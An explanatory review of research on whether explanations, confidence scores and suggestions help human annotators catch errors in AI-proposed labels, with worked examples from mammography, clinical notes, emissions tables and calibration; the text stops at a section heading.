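# Can explanations help annotators find errors in AI-proposed labels?

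## What an annotator needs in order to check a proposed label

Data annotators attach labels to images, texts or records that are used to train or test machine-learning models. For example, they label a chest radiograph "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a social media comment "hateful" or "acceptable". Labelling by hand is slow, and expensive when it requires a specialist, so many projects first have an existing model propose a label for every item, which an annotator then accepts or replaces. Practitioners call these proposed labels pre-annotations. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes annotation work shrinking from weeks to days.

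The accuracy of the dataset then depends on the annotator noticing when the model is wrong. A wrong label that the annotator misses is treated the same as one a specialist worked out from scratch. If the proposing model tends to overlook small areas of collapsed lung and annotators don't catch this, a diagnostic model trained on the labels will learn to treat such images as normal, and it may go on to propose labels for the next dataset. A moderation model can likewise learn to mark a harmless dialect word as abuse. Wrong labels in a test set can also lead a hospital to buy the worse of two systems. If 50 of 1,000 labels carry mistakes inherited from a model, a new system that makes only those 50 mistakes scores 100%, while a system that makes none scores 95%.

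Such errors are also hard to notice later. According to earlier work that Beck and colleagues review, mistakes in pre-annotated data tend to follow a pattern, whereas people labelling on their own make more random ones. Collecting more data of the same kind will not average out patterned mistakes. Projects often check quality by having two people label the same item and measuring how often they agree, but this can miss errors because two annotators who accept the same wrong suggestion will agree. The remaining check is to compare labels with a reference label, which scorers treat as correct. Reference labels usually come from experts, who sometimes disagree among themselves.

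### What the annotator may see

Some interfaces show only the proposed label. Others also help the annotator judge it, often with a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that the model or a separate method produces afterwards.

A heatmap colours the parts of an image, or the words of a text, that some method scores as important to the output. An attention map looks similar but shows the internal weights that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, uses to combine parts of its input. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) note in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* that it remains controversial whether those weights explain anything. A confidence score is a number such as 87%, and it is informative to the extent that the model is right about 87% of the time when it shows that number. A written reason is a sentence or paragraph in which a language model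 states why the label fits. Some interfaces instead show a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that the model writes before its answer.

The remaining aids give the annotator something to consult or examine. A cited source is a document or passage the annotator can read, such as a clinical guideline. A named feature describes the evidence in the field's terms, such as "irregular margin" for a breast lesion. A similar example is an already labelled item that resembles the one under review, with the same label or, for contrast, a different one.

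### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for judging explanations that are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give an invented example of a plausible explanation that is not faithful. A language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and justifies the prediction with the white blood cell count and the serotonin level. A physician finds this medically sensible and accepts it, but the prediction came from the number of days since the last visit, or from the weekday of the appointment. In their example of the reverse, a student asks a model what 5!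 is. A faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, which doesn't help a student who needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe language models' written reasons as highly plausible but questionably faithful. They argue that a model has no access to the internal process that produced its label, and that its training favours coherent, agreeable text whether or not the label is right. They cite recent studies in which readers often found such reasons persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

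Researchers disagree about whether annotators need faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over a text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The heatmap reveals nothing about how the model works, yet people who see it will do better at their task, because highlighted punctuation looks silly and appears only when the model is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) concludes that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decisions about single cases. Herrewijnen and colleagues, however, hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

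Both positions have merit. If punctuation marks are highlighted on errors only by coincidence, the pattern may not hold in next month's data, which is a good reason to prefer explanations with some real connection to the model. But faithfulness alone isn't enough to find wrong labels. If a faithful explanation shows that the epilepsy model relied on the weekday, the physician learns that the model is worthless, which is very useful to whoever decides whether to use it. However, the explanation looks equally absurd for every patient, including those whose label happens to be right, so it doesn't help the physician tell which labels need changing.

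### Four measures of a review

Experimenters need a suitable score to measure whether an aid helps annotators. Beck and colleagues use two that apply directly to labelling projects: undercorrection, the share of wrong proposed labels that annotators leave unchanged, and overcorrection, the share of correct proposed labels that they reject.

Two more measures come from research on advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), each person answers alone, sees the model's answer, and then answers again. Among cases where the person was first wrong and the model was right, adoption of correct advice (RAIR) is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Among cases where the person was first right and the model was wrong, resistance to incorrect advice (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

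In an invented example, an annotator labels 100 comments as hateful or acceptable, and the model's proposed label is right for 80 of them. The annotator labels the comments once with only the proposed label, and once with the label and an explanation, with no memory of the other round.

| First answer | Proposed label | Comments | Final answer right, label only | Final answer right, with explanation |
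|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 8 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 74 | 81 |

Take the label-only column. Of the 20 wrong proposed labels the annotator fixes 10 and leaves 10, so undercorrection is 10/20. Of the 80 correct ones the annotator ends up rejecting 16, so overcorrection is 16/80. The annotator started out wrong against a correct label 24 times and switched 8 times, for an RAIR of 8/24. RSR is 10/14. The same steps for the other column give this comparison:

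| Measure | Label only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 81% |
| Undercorrection | 50% | 65% |
| Overcorrection | 20% | 7.5% |
| RAIR | 33% | 75% |
| RSR | 71% | 50% |

Accuracy rose by seven points while the number of wrong labels caught fell from ten to seven. This can happen because correct proposed labels outnumber wrong ones four to one, so anything that makes the annotator more willing to accept labels will tend to raise the average. Accepting every label unread would have scored 80%, better than the annotator did with the label alone. The explanation in this example would even pass Schemmer and colleagues' test for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and model together to do better than either does separately. Together they scored 81%, compared with 70% for the annotator and 80% for the model.

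Something similar happens with real people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong first answers but abandoned 23 right ones. A labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues shows a weaker version of this pattern. When the interface required annotators to type in a corrected value, their raw accuracy was 68% instead of 66%, but they let more wrong labels through. Accuracy did not differ in a regression that controlled for who the annotators were.

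RSR and undercorrection both concern wrong labels, but they can differ. The six comments in the table on which annotator and model were both wrong count towards undercorrection but not RSR, because the annotator neither resisted wrong advice nor gave in to it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the competing terms. Older usage calls such a case over-reliance, while the scheme with RAIR and RSR has no name for it. Leaving these cases out makes sense in a study of how advice influences people. Schemmer and colleagues want the person's first answer because agreement alone may only mean that the model confirmed what the person already thought. For a labelling project, undercorrection is the better guide, because every wrong label harms the dataset, however it got there.

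*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which recorded people's own answers before showing them the model's. In ordinary pre-annotation, the annotator sees the proposed label from the start and never records an independent opinion, so nobody can compute RAIR or RSR. Fok and Weld point out that an explanation shown before people have made up their minds can anchor them to the model's answer. Experiments that collect a first answer may therefore make the aids they test look more helpful than they would be in a labelling project.

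Asking annotators whether they trust or like an explanation is no substitute for any of these measures. Pafla and colleagues had 136 people judge whether answers to questions about a text were correct, using various kinds of heatmap and written reason as explanations. Participants who trusted the system less and were less satisfied with its explanations generally did better. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong, so distrust helped more than it would in most labelling projects. Even so, anyone using a satisfaction survey to choose the best explanations would have chosen the wrong ones.

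### When an explanation carries information about errors

An explanation helps an annotator find errors only if it looks different when the label is wrong. It may look less plausible, or it may turn out to be wrong when the annotator checks it.

How much it has to change is a matter of arithmetic. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as a signal, worth as much as the decisions it improves, and they update beliefs about the true state of affairs with Bayes' rule. Applied to labels, the rule reads:

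P(wrong | plausible) = P(plausible | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(plausible)

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 labels, 100 of which are wrong, and an annotator judges whether the explanation for each label is plausible. In case A, the annotator finds the explanation plausible for 90% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. In case B, the figures are 90% and 30%.

| Case | Explanation looks | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
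|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plausible | 810 | 80 | 9.0% |
| A | Implausible | 90 | 20 | 18.2% |
| B | Plausible | 810 | 30 | 3.6% |
| B | Implausible | 90 | 70 | 43.8% |

Before reading anything, the annotator should put the chance of an error at 10%. In case A, a plausible explanation lowers it to 9%, which is hardly worth the reading time, and an implausible one raises it to 18%. In case B, a plausible explanation lowers it to 3.6% and an implausible one raises it to 44%. More of the explanations in case A seem plausible, so they may well be better written and more pleasant to use, but they are far less useful for finding errors.

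Suppose the annotator re-examines from scratch only the items with an implausible explanation. In case A, they would check 110 items and find 20 errors, compared with 11 in a random 110. In case B, they would check 160 items and find 70 errors, compared with 16 in a random 160. Most of the labels they check would still be correct in both cases. An implausible explanation is therefore only a reason to re-examine a label, because rejecting every such label would discard 90 correct ones to remove 20 wrong ones in case A or 70 in case B.

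If explanations look plausible equally often for correct and wrong labels, the chance that a label is wrong stays at 10% whether or not its explanation looks plausible. If a model instead gives plausible explanations for 95% of its wrong labels and 90% of its correct ones, a plausible explanation would raise the chance of error slightly, to 10.5%, yet most readers would take it as reassurance.

These rates depend on the reader as much as on the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. The same explanations could therefore put a crowdworker in case A and a specialist in case B.

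Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reader, who could extract all the information in a radiograph, would gain nothing from a heatmap laid over it. A method derives the explanation from the input and the model's output, so the explanation adds no information about the true label beyond what those two contain. Human annotators can still benefit because they overlook things and get tired, and an explanation can direct them to evidence already in front of them.

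Fok and Weld think useful explanations let a person verify an answer with less effort than solving the problem would take. In their example, a model predicts that a maze has a way through and highlights the path. Anyone can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the explanation is wrong, though the maze might still have another way through. Highlighted words in a product review don't allow such a check, because they show what may have influenced the model but not whether its label is right. Of the 29 experimental tasks Fok and Weld tabulate, five had explanations that allowed verification, and in all five, people and the model together did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 tasks showed such a gain, and in those three, the label and a confidence score were enough to produce it without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the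 studies themselves after the results had been published.

Measurements are mixed on whether the explanations that models produce differ between correct and wrong labels. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) reports that language models' reasons for wrong predictions mentioned words that counted against the predicted label more often than those for correct ones. For example, a model might label a review positive but give a reason that mentions "disappointing". The difference held across all the datasets in the study. But a reference classifier did the scoring, and a difference that software can measure over many texts may be too small for a person to notice in one.

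*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies a task close to labelling, deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Claude-4.6's explanations of its own predictions were clearly more faithful when the predictions were correct, but including worked examples in the prompt removed most of this difference. For ChatGPT-5, LLaMA-3.1 and separate post-hoc methods, faithfulness hardly varied with correctness. The paper counts this consistency as an advantage of the post-hoc methods, and a developer comparing methods may well agree. An annotator looking for errors would want faithfulness to differ between correct and incorrect predictions, although annotators can't see faithfulness on the screen.

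People also respond to cues that carry no information. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with advice from a model that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see whether the photographs and the specifications had led to the same assessment. The experimenters chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so agreement did not indicate correctness. Seeing agreement still made participants follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and seeing disagreement did not make them more careful. The participants were appraising cars rather than labelling, but an annotator who checks a label less carefully because its explanation is tidy is making the same inference, which is sound only if the model's wrong labels come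 with less tidy explanations.

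## Mammograms, clinical notes and emissions tables: suggestions shown without explanations

To judge whether explanations help, we need to know how many wrong labels people catch when they see only the suggestion and the source material. Three experiments come close to measuring this. In one, radiologists graded mammograms, which is a diagnostic task. The other two studied labelling, on clinical notes and on tables from company reports. The share of wrong suggestions that people corrected ranged from about a fifth to more than four fifths, and much of that variation seems to come from the kind of error.

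### Mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The years of experience below come from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

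| Readers | Average experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Correct over the last 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column assumes that the published rates hold for the last 40 mammograms, of which 28 had right suggestions and 12 had wrong ones. The two less experienced groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, which would have scored 70%. The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best, but still misgraded more than half of the mammograms that had them.

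The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones but has no comparison with reading without AI, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions did more good than harm. If the inexperienced readers would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. The suggestions would then help overall as long as fewer than a third of them were wrong. If the readers would have managed 75% alone, the suggestions would help overall only if fewer than about 8% were wrong.

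An incorrect grade is also not always undercorrection, because a radiologist may reject the wrong category and then pick another wrong one. The 80% rate of wrong final grades among inexperienced readers is therefore an upper limit on the share of wrong suggestions they accepted.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readers' decisions had no consequences for patients. Sánchez takes the result as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not treat the percentages as estimates for a real clinic. That seems right, and the percentages should not be treated as estimates for labelling projects either, although the task closely resembles pre-annotation, since the reader sees a category and has to accept or replace it.

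The suggestions may not have been shown entirely on their own. A figure caption in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal, describes an interface that displayed the result as a heatmap, which the reader could turn off. The numbers in the table are therefore not a clean baseline for judging heatmaps, though the heatmap plainly did not prevent most readers from being misled by the wrong categories.

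AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists graded 200 mammograms, first unaided and then, at least a month later, with AI suggestions. The researchers, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology, had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category to make them wrong but believable. When radiologists saw a wrong suggestion before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). The rate was 42% among the least experienced and 30% among the most experienced, but each group had only two readers.

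The figure here is 36%, whereas up to 80% of the comparable grades in the other experiment were wrong. This may be because Pesapane's radiologists had already read every mammogram once without help, and because the 36% counts only cases where they followed the wrong advice, not every wrong grade. The two studies also used different images and readers. We can say with some confidence only that specialists often accept a plausible wrong category when they see one, and that experience makes this less common but does not eliminate it.

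### Clinical notes

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied labelling directly in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. Their 18 clinicians were 14 third- or fourth-year medical students and four medical graduates. Each spent about eight hours marking the clinical concepts in hospital notes and matching each concept to one of more than 400,000 in a medical vocabulary. To label "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc", for example, an annotator has to work out that "carbo" is the drug carboplatin and that "dc" means discontinuing it rather than discharging the patient.

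The annotators first chose which words to mark, and the software then offered some annotators a list of ten possible labels. A control group got no list and had to search the vocabulary. For a third group, Levy and colleagues removed the correct label from the list for some terms the model normally handled well.

The annotators had developed a good sense of where the model was weak. They looked beyond its list more than 80% of the time for terms where it never suggested the right label, but only 73% of the time for terms where the right label had been removed from the list. They marked and labelled only 53% of this second set of terms correctly, compared with 76% in both the group with the intact list and the group with no list, so for these terms a list without the right label was worse than no list. Annotators who could not find the label tended to choose a related one, such as "ultrasonography"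 for an echocardiogram, or to conclude that the vocabulary had no entry.

This matters for any aid that teaches annotators a model's typical errors. Knowing that a model is bad at rare procedures helps annotators catch its mistakes on them, but makes an unexpected mistake on a common term harder to catch, because annotators have good reason to trust the model there.

In the second stage, the software pre-annotated about three quarters of the concepts by marking the words and filling in a label, which the annotator could accept with one click, change or delete. The marks were in the right places, and 85% of the labels were correct. Annotators accepted more than 99% of the suggestions in which both the marks and the label were correct. When the label was wrong, the median annotator accepted it unchanged 17% of the time.

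That rate of undercorrection is much lower than one would expect from the mammogram figures. The errors were probably easier to see, since a wrong vocabulary entry often has a name that doesn't fit the sentence, while two neighbouring BI-RADS categories can both look reasonable. The mistakes that annotators missed are consistent with this explanation. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten annotators accepted it. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a patient whose heart condition was apical ballooning.

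The screen showed each concept's category, and a button opened its definition. Either would have exposed these errors, but the annotators who made them did not open the definitions and apparently ignored the categories. An explanation could likewise contain the fact that contradicts the label and still not help an annotator who already finds the label's name convincing.

One annotator accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another accepted 58%, although the first had shown below-average skill in the first stage and the second above-average skill. Some annotators also saw a flag marking each label as high or low confidence. The flags were informative, since high-confidence labels were right 90% of the time and low-confidence labels 70%, but they made no noticeable difference to how many wrong labels people changed. Several annotators said they paid little attention to the flags.

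For one group, Levy and colleagues added suggestions that marked text that should have been left unmarked, such as the word "sister" or a phrase that ran across two sentences. Annotators kept a third of these on average. No annotator marked any of the examples listed in the paper without having seen it suggested.

### Labels the model left out

The software had left about a quarter of the concepts unmarked, and the annotators were supposed to find these themselves. Annotators who saw suggestions found a median of 58% of them, compared with 74% for those who didn't. All the annotators without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the heart's right ventricle, but only 46% of those with suggestions did.

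Only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, so the 74% alone is weak evidence. Comparing each annotator with their own earlier work is more persuasive. Between the first stage and the second, annotators who now had suggestions did an average of 12% worse on comparable concepts, while those who still had none did 4% better. Only one person with suggestions improved.

None of the annotators noticed this, and in the exit survey all of them said the suggestions had made the remaining concepts easier to mark. One annotator who reported double-checking for unmarked parts had gone from finding 63% of these concepts to 37%.

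The suggestions still made the labels slightly more complete overall, since people working from scratch also overlook easy concepts. Levy and colleagues' rates can be applied, roughly, to 100 concepts of which the software marks 76:

| | Missed among the 76 the software marked | Missed among the 24 it left out | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With suggestions | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Without suggestions | 8 | 6 | 14 |

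Annotators leave fewer gaps when they see suggestions, but nearly all the remaining gaps are where the model already had one, and a model trained on these labels would have the same gaps.

Explanations of individual labels cannot help annotators find terms the model failed to mark. If the software marks "TNBC" and adds a written reason, the annotator can check whether the reason fits. But "RV thrombus" is unmarked, so it has no reason, confidence score or source to check. Better explanations might even cause annotators to miss more of these terms by holding their attention on the marked text, although Levy and colleagues did not test that. This limitation applies to tasks in which the model chooses what to label. When every item gets a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the negative answer is also a proposed label and can come with an explanation.

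They suggest a different remedy, in which one annotator works without suggestions and a second adds whatever the software found that the first did not.

A closely parallel experiment in mammography did properly compare aided and unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that outlined suspicious regions and scored each one. The tool failed to flag a cancer in 14 of the cases. Median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detected) on those cases fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

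In another 14 cases, the tool had flagged something harmless. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool and 21% without it. They could inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but they had no mark to inspect when the tool missed a cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked less intently at the cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, a small change compared with the fall of 32 points. The experiment was small and contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, but it suggests that the effect Levy and colleagues found is not limited to medical students or text.

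Omissions matter most in de-identification, the removal of names, dates and other identifying details from medical records before researchers use them, because one overlooked name can expose a patient. Projects in this field now routinely rely on pre-annotation. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes 4,470 hospital notes from Antwerp in which a model suggested the identifiers and one physician reviewed them. The model had learned from earlier annotations in the same project, so it could have learned to miss any kinds of identifiers they had missed. Two physicians independently annotated a separate test set of 300 notes.

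A second reviewer helps less than one might think. For *Morpheus* (2026), a de-identification tool for Greek, two clinicians independently corrected the same 500 pre-annotated notes, and a senior surgeon settled their disagreements. The project measured their agreement with an F1 score, which for two annotators is:

F1 = 2 × (identifiers both marked) / (identifiers the first marked + identifiers the second marked)

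This formula does not count identifiers that both clinicians overlook. Suppose the notes contain 100 identifiers and the model marks 90 of them. If both clinicians keep those 90 and add the same two, their agreement is 2 × 92 / 184, or 100%, even though eight identifiers are still exposed. The surgeon never sees those eight because the clinicians did not disagree about them. There is no evidence that this happened with the Greek notes, but a high agreement score could not rule it out.

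People also miss identifiers when no model has suggested labels. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The paper describes no pre-annotation. Language models removed 414 items that were not in the reference labels. An expert checked 49 of these and found that all were genuine identifiers, mostly local ones like the hospital's abbreviation, "TCH". *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification in Emergency Department* reports that models also found identifying details in 65 of 2,066 notes that human annotators had classed as anonymous.

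These results complicate the case against suggestions, because a model and a person can each catch what the other misses, as long as they don't miss the same things. Pre-annotation with a single model tends to make people miss what the model misses, which loses part of the benefit of having both. The results also matter for measurement, because an experimenter who counts missed errors against incomplete reference labels will count too few.

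### Do suggestions always pull annotators towards the model?

Older studies of clinical text report mixed results. *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* (2018) cites one team that saved 14% to 21.5% of the time per item without losing quality, and another that reported contrasting results. Levy and colleagues point out that such studies generally had two to four annotators and looked at overall agreement, not at what people did with wrong suggestions.

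A recent study with a reassuring result has the same weakness. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists extract details such as tumour grade from 893 cancer reports with a language model's answers already filled in, and from 196 of the same reports without those answers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches due to chance, differed by only 0.015 on average between the two conditions. Chow and colleagues conclude that the suggestions did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

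This is evidence against a large effect. If the pathologists had been copying the model, they should have agreed with each other noticeably more when both could see its answers. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the model's wrong answers they corrected. About 92% of the model's answers were right, so even if the pathologists often missed its errors, an average over all answers would barely change.

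In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to tag quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw tags suggested by a language model and others saw none. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. The final tags were significantly closer to the model's when crowdworkers saw its suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but most groups felt more confident in their answers.

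People can reasonably disagree about the theme of a quote, so Schroeder and colleagues had no right answers to score against and can't say whether the tags got better or worse. But when they used the assisted tags as reference labels to test the language model, its score went up significantly. A project that builds its test set this way is partly grading the model against its own suggestions.

The two studies are compatible. A pathology report usually states the tumour grade, so a specialist can look it up. The theme of a conversation is a matter of judgement, so a plausible suggestion may decide which theme an annotator chooses. If so, suggestions would influence annotators most when the source material leaves the label most open to judgement.

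### Emissions tables

Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 crowdworkers a task with definite answers. The workers looked at ten tables from company reports, each with a proposed value for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year, and decided whether the value was correct. The "AI" was again simulated, which let the experimenters plant errors like those that language models had made on the same kind of table. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong proposed values.

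**Making a correction.** The requirement to type in a corrected value, mentioned in the previous section, applied to half of the participants. The others only had to click "incorrect". Participants who had to type accepted more wrong values, but their raw accuracy was two points higher because they also rejected fewer correct ones.

With three right and four wrong values, the score is:

accuracy = [3 × (1 − overcorrection) + 4 × (1 − undercorrection)] / 7

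If undercorrection had risen by, say, three points, overcorrection would have had to fall by almost nine points for accuracy to rise by two. The extra typing seems to have discouraged rejections in general, including many mistaken ones.

That two-point gain disappeared in the regression, but the drops in rejections and overcorrection remained. The two results are closer than they look, because the gain was only modestly significant in the raw comparison (p = 0.028). The regression also adjusts for time spent on the task, which the typing requirement may have affected, so the two analyses measure slightly different effects. In both, accuracy hardly changed, but needless rejections made up a smaller share of the mistakes and missed errors a larger one.

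Whether a project should accept that shift depends on what happens after a rejection. If annotators replace good values with bad ones, discouraging needless rejections protects the dataset, particularly when most suggestions are right. If a second person checks every rejected value, a needless rejection wastes only some time, while a missed error stays in the data. Beck and colleagues recommend dividing the work this way, with one group judging suggestions and another supplying corrections, so that marking a suggestion "incorrect" takes no more effort than marking it "correct".

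The finding is also relevant to explanations. Even when an explanation convinces an annotator that a label is wrong, the annotator still has to find the right one, and some will accept the wrong label to avoid that work.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view rejected more values, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. This held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, but they could not assign attitudes at random, and their test, like Pafla and colleagues', favoured sceptics. Four of the seven scored values were wrong, so rejecting every value would have scored 57% and accepting every value 43%.

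A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no measurable effect. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. Participants who saw three wrong values from the AI at the start were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three right ones. Participants spent 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, so the errors do not seem to have made them hesitate.

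**Kinds of error.** What made a large difference was the type of mistake.

| Error in the proposed value | What the annotator must do to notice it | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | Compare the value with the table | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or emissions category | Check the row and column headings | about 77% |
| Value that breaks a rule of the task | Know the rule and apply it | 31% |

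Under the rules, a valid figure had to cover the whole company, for instance, and be an absolute amount rather than a percentage. The rules appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. Most participants still missed these errors, although they had all the information they needed to find them.

A lack of expertise can also lead people to reject a correct label. The value suggested for one table, from BlackBerry, was correct, but recognising this required knowing that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly.

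The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because there were so few tables that each type of error depends on one or two examples, and a confusing table could account for part of the gap. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so people extracting the values themselves might have made some of these errors just as often. The ordering still makes sense, because annotators are good at comparing a suggestion with something on the page but poor at applying a rule they have only just learned.

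Different errors would therefore call for different explanations. If the cell that a value came from were highlighted, an annotator would see almost immediately that a figure was from the wrong year. But if the figure covered only one of a company's factories, the same highlight would lead the annotator to a number that is in the table under the right year, which could make the wrong value look confirmed. To help annotators catch that error, the explanation would have to state the rule and show which words in the table bear on it.

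## Product reviews and law-exam questions: confidence scores compared with explanations

A confidence score estimates how likely a label is to be right but gives no reason for it. Annotators can read the score at a glance, and a project can use it to decide which labels they should check. An explanation takes more effort to produce and more time to read, so to be worth adding, it should help annotators catch errors they would miss with the score alone. Experiments have tested whether explanations do this on product reviews, which are a real labelling task, and on exam questions, mazes and contracts.

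### How a model's output becomes a percentage

A classifier computes a raw score for each possible label. A formula called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of a label = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

If a review scores 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the share for "positive" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%. The interface shows the largest share as the confidence score. Other numbers can be used instead, such as the margin between the two most likely labels or the output of a second model trained to select labels for review.

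Nothing in the formula ensures that the model is right 88% of the time when it shows 88%. To check calibration, developers take items that have reference labels, sort them into bands by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of labels that are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bands of (labels in band / all labels) × |share right − average confidence|

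Developers can correct the confidence scores after training, but this does not make the model better at the task. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a constant chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 would lower the confidence in the example from 88% to 73%. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases and converts the model's original confidence into the accuracy observed at that level.

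### Sending uncertain labels to review

Take an invented project in which a model proposes 1,000 labels:

| Confidence shown | Labels | Errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 40 | 95% |
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 60% |

Because the model is perfectly calibrated, 80 of the 200 labels with 60% confidence are wrong. If annotators review only those labels, they do a fifth of the work and see 80 of the 120 errors, whereas 200 labels picked at random would contain about 24. Software can also sort labels by confidence before anyone reads them, but somebody has to read all 1,000 explanations to sort labels by whether their explanations look plausible.

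The 40 errors at 95% go into the dataset without review. Some of the other 80 may also remain, because annotators don't always correct the wrong labels they review. If they left 17% of those 80 unchanged, the same share as the median annotator in Levy and colleagues' experiment, about 14 would remain.

Leaving the confident labels alone can still be the right policy. An annotator who is right 90% of the time and relabels those 800 items from scratch would make 80 errors instead of 40. Fok and Weld argue that relying on a model is appropriate whenever the model is more likely to be right than the person, even if a particular label turns out to be wrong. They call this strategy-graded reliance. Under the usual definition, accepting any of the 40 wrong labels would be over-reliance.

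If the model is overconfident and shows 99% and 85% for the same two groups, the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 8 percentage points. Anyone who believes the scores will expect 38 errors instead of 120, and a rule to review everything below 80% will send nothing to review. This is easy to fix by recalibration, which would restore the original scores, because the labels are still in the right order. A project that always reviews its least confident fifth would review the same labels either way.

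Overconfidence does more harm when it mainly affects incorrect labels. If 40 of the 80 errors at 60% had received a score of 95%, there would be 840 labels at 95% with 80 errors, and 160 labels at 60% with 40 errors. Reviewing the 60% labels would then expose only a third of all the errors. Recalibration would lower 95% to about 90% and raise 60% to 75%, but the 40 misplaced errors would stay in the confident group. A project can estimate the number of such errors by checking a random sample of confident labels, but this finds only the few in the sample.

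Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that showed 88% confidence for all 1,000 labels would be perfectly calibrated, since 880 of them are right, but annotators couldn't use its scores to find the errors.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-exam questions

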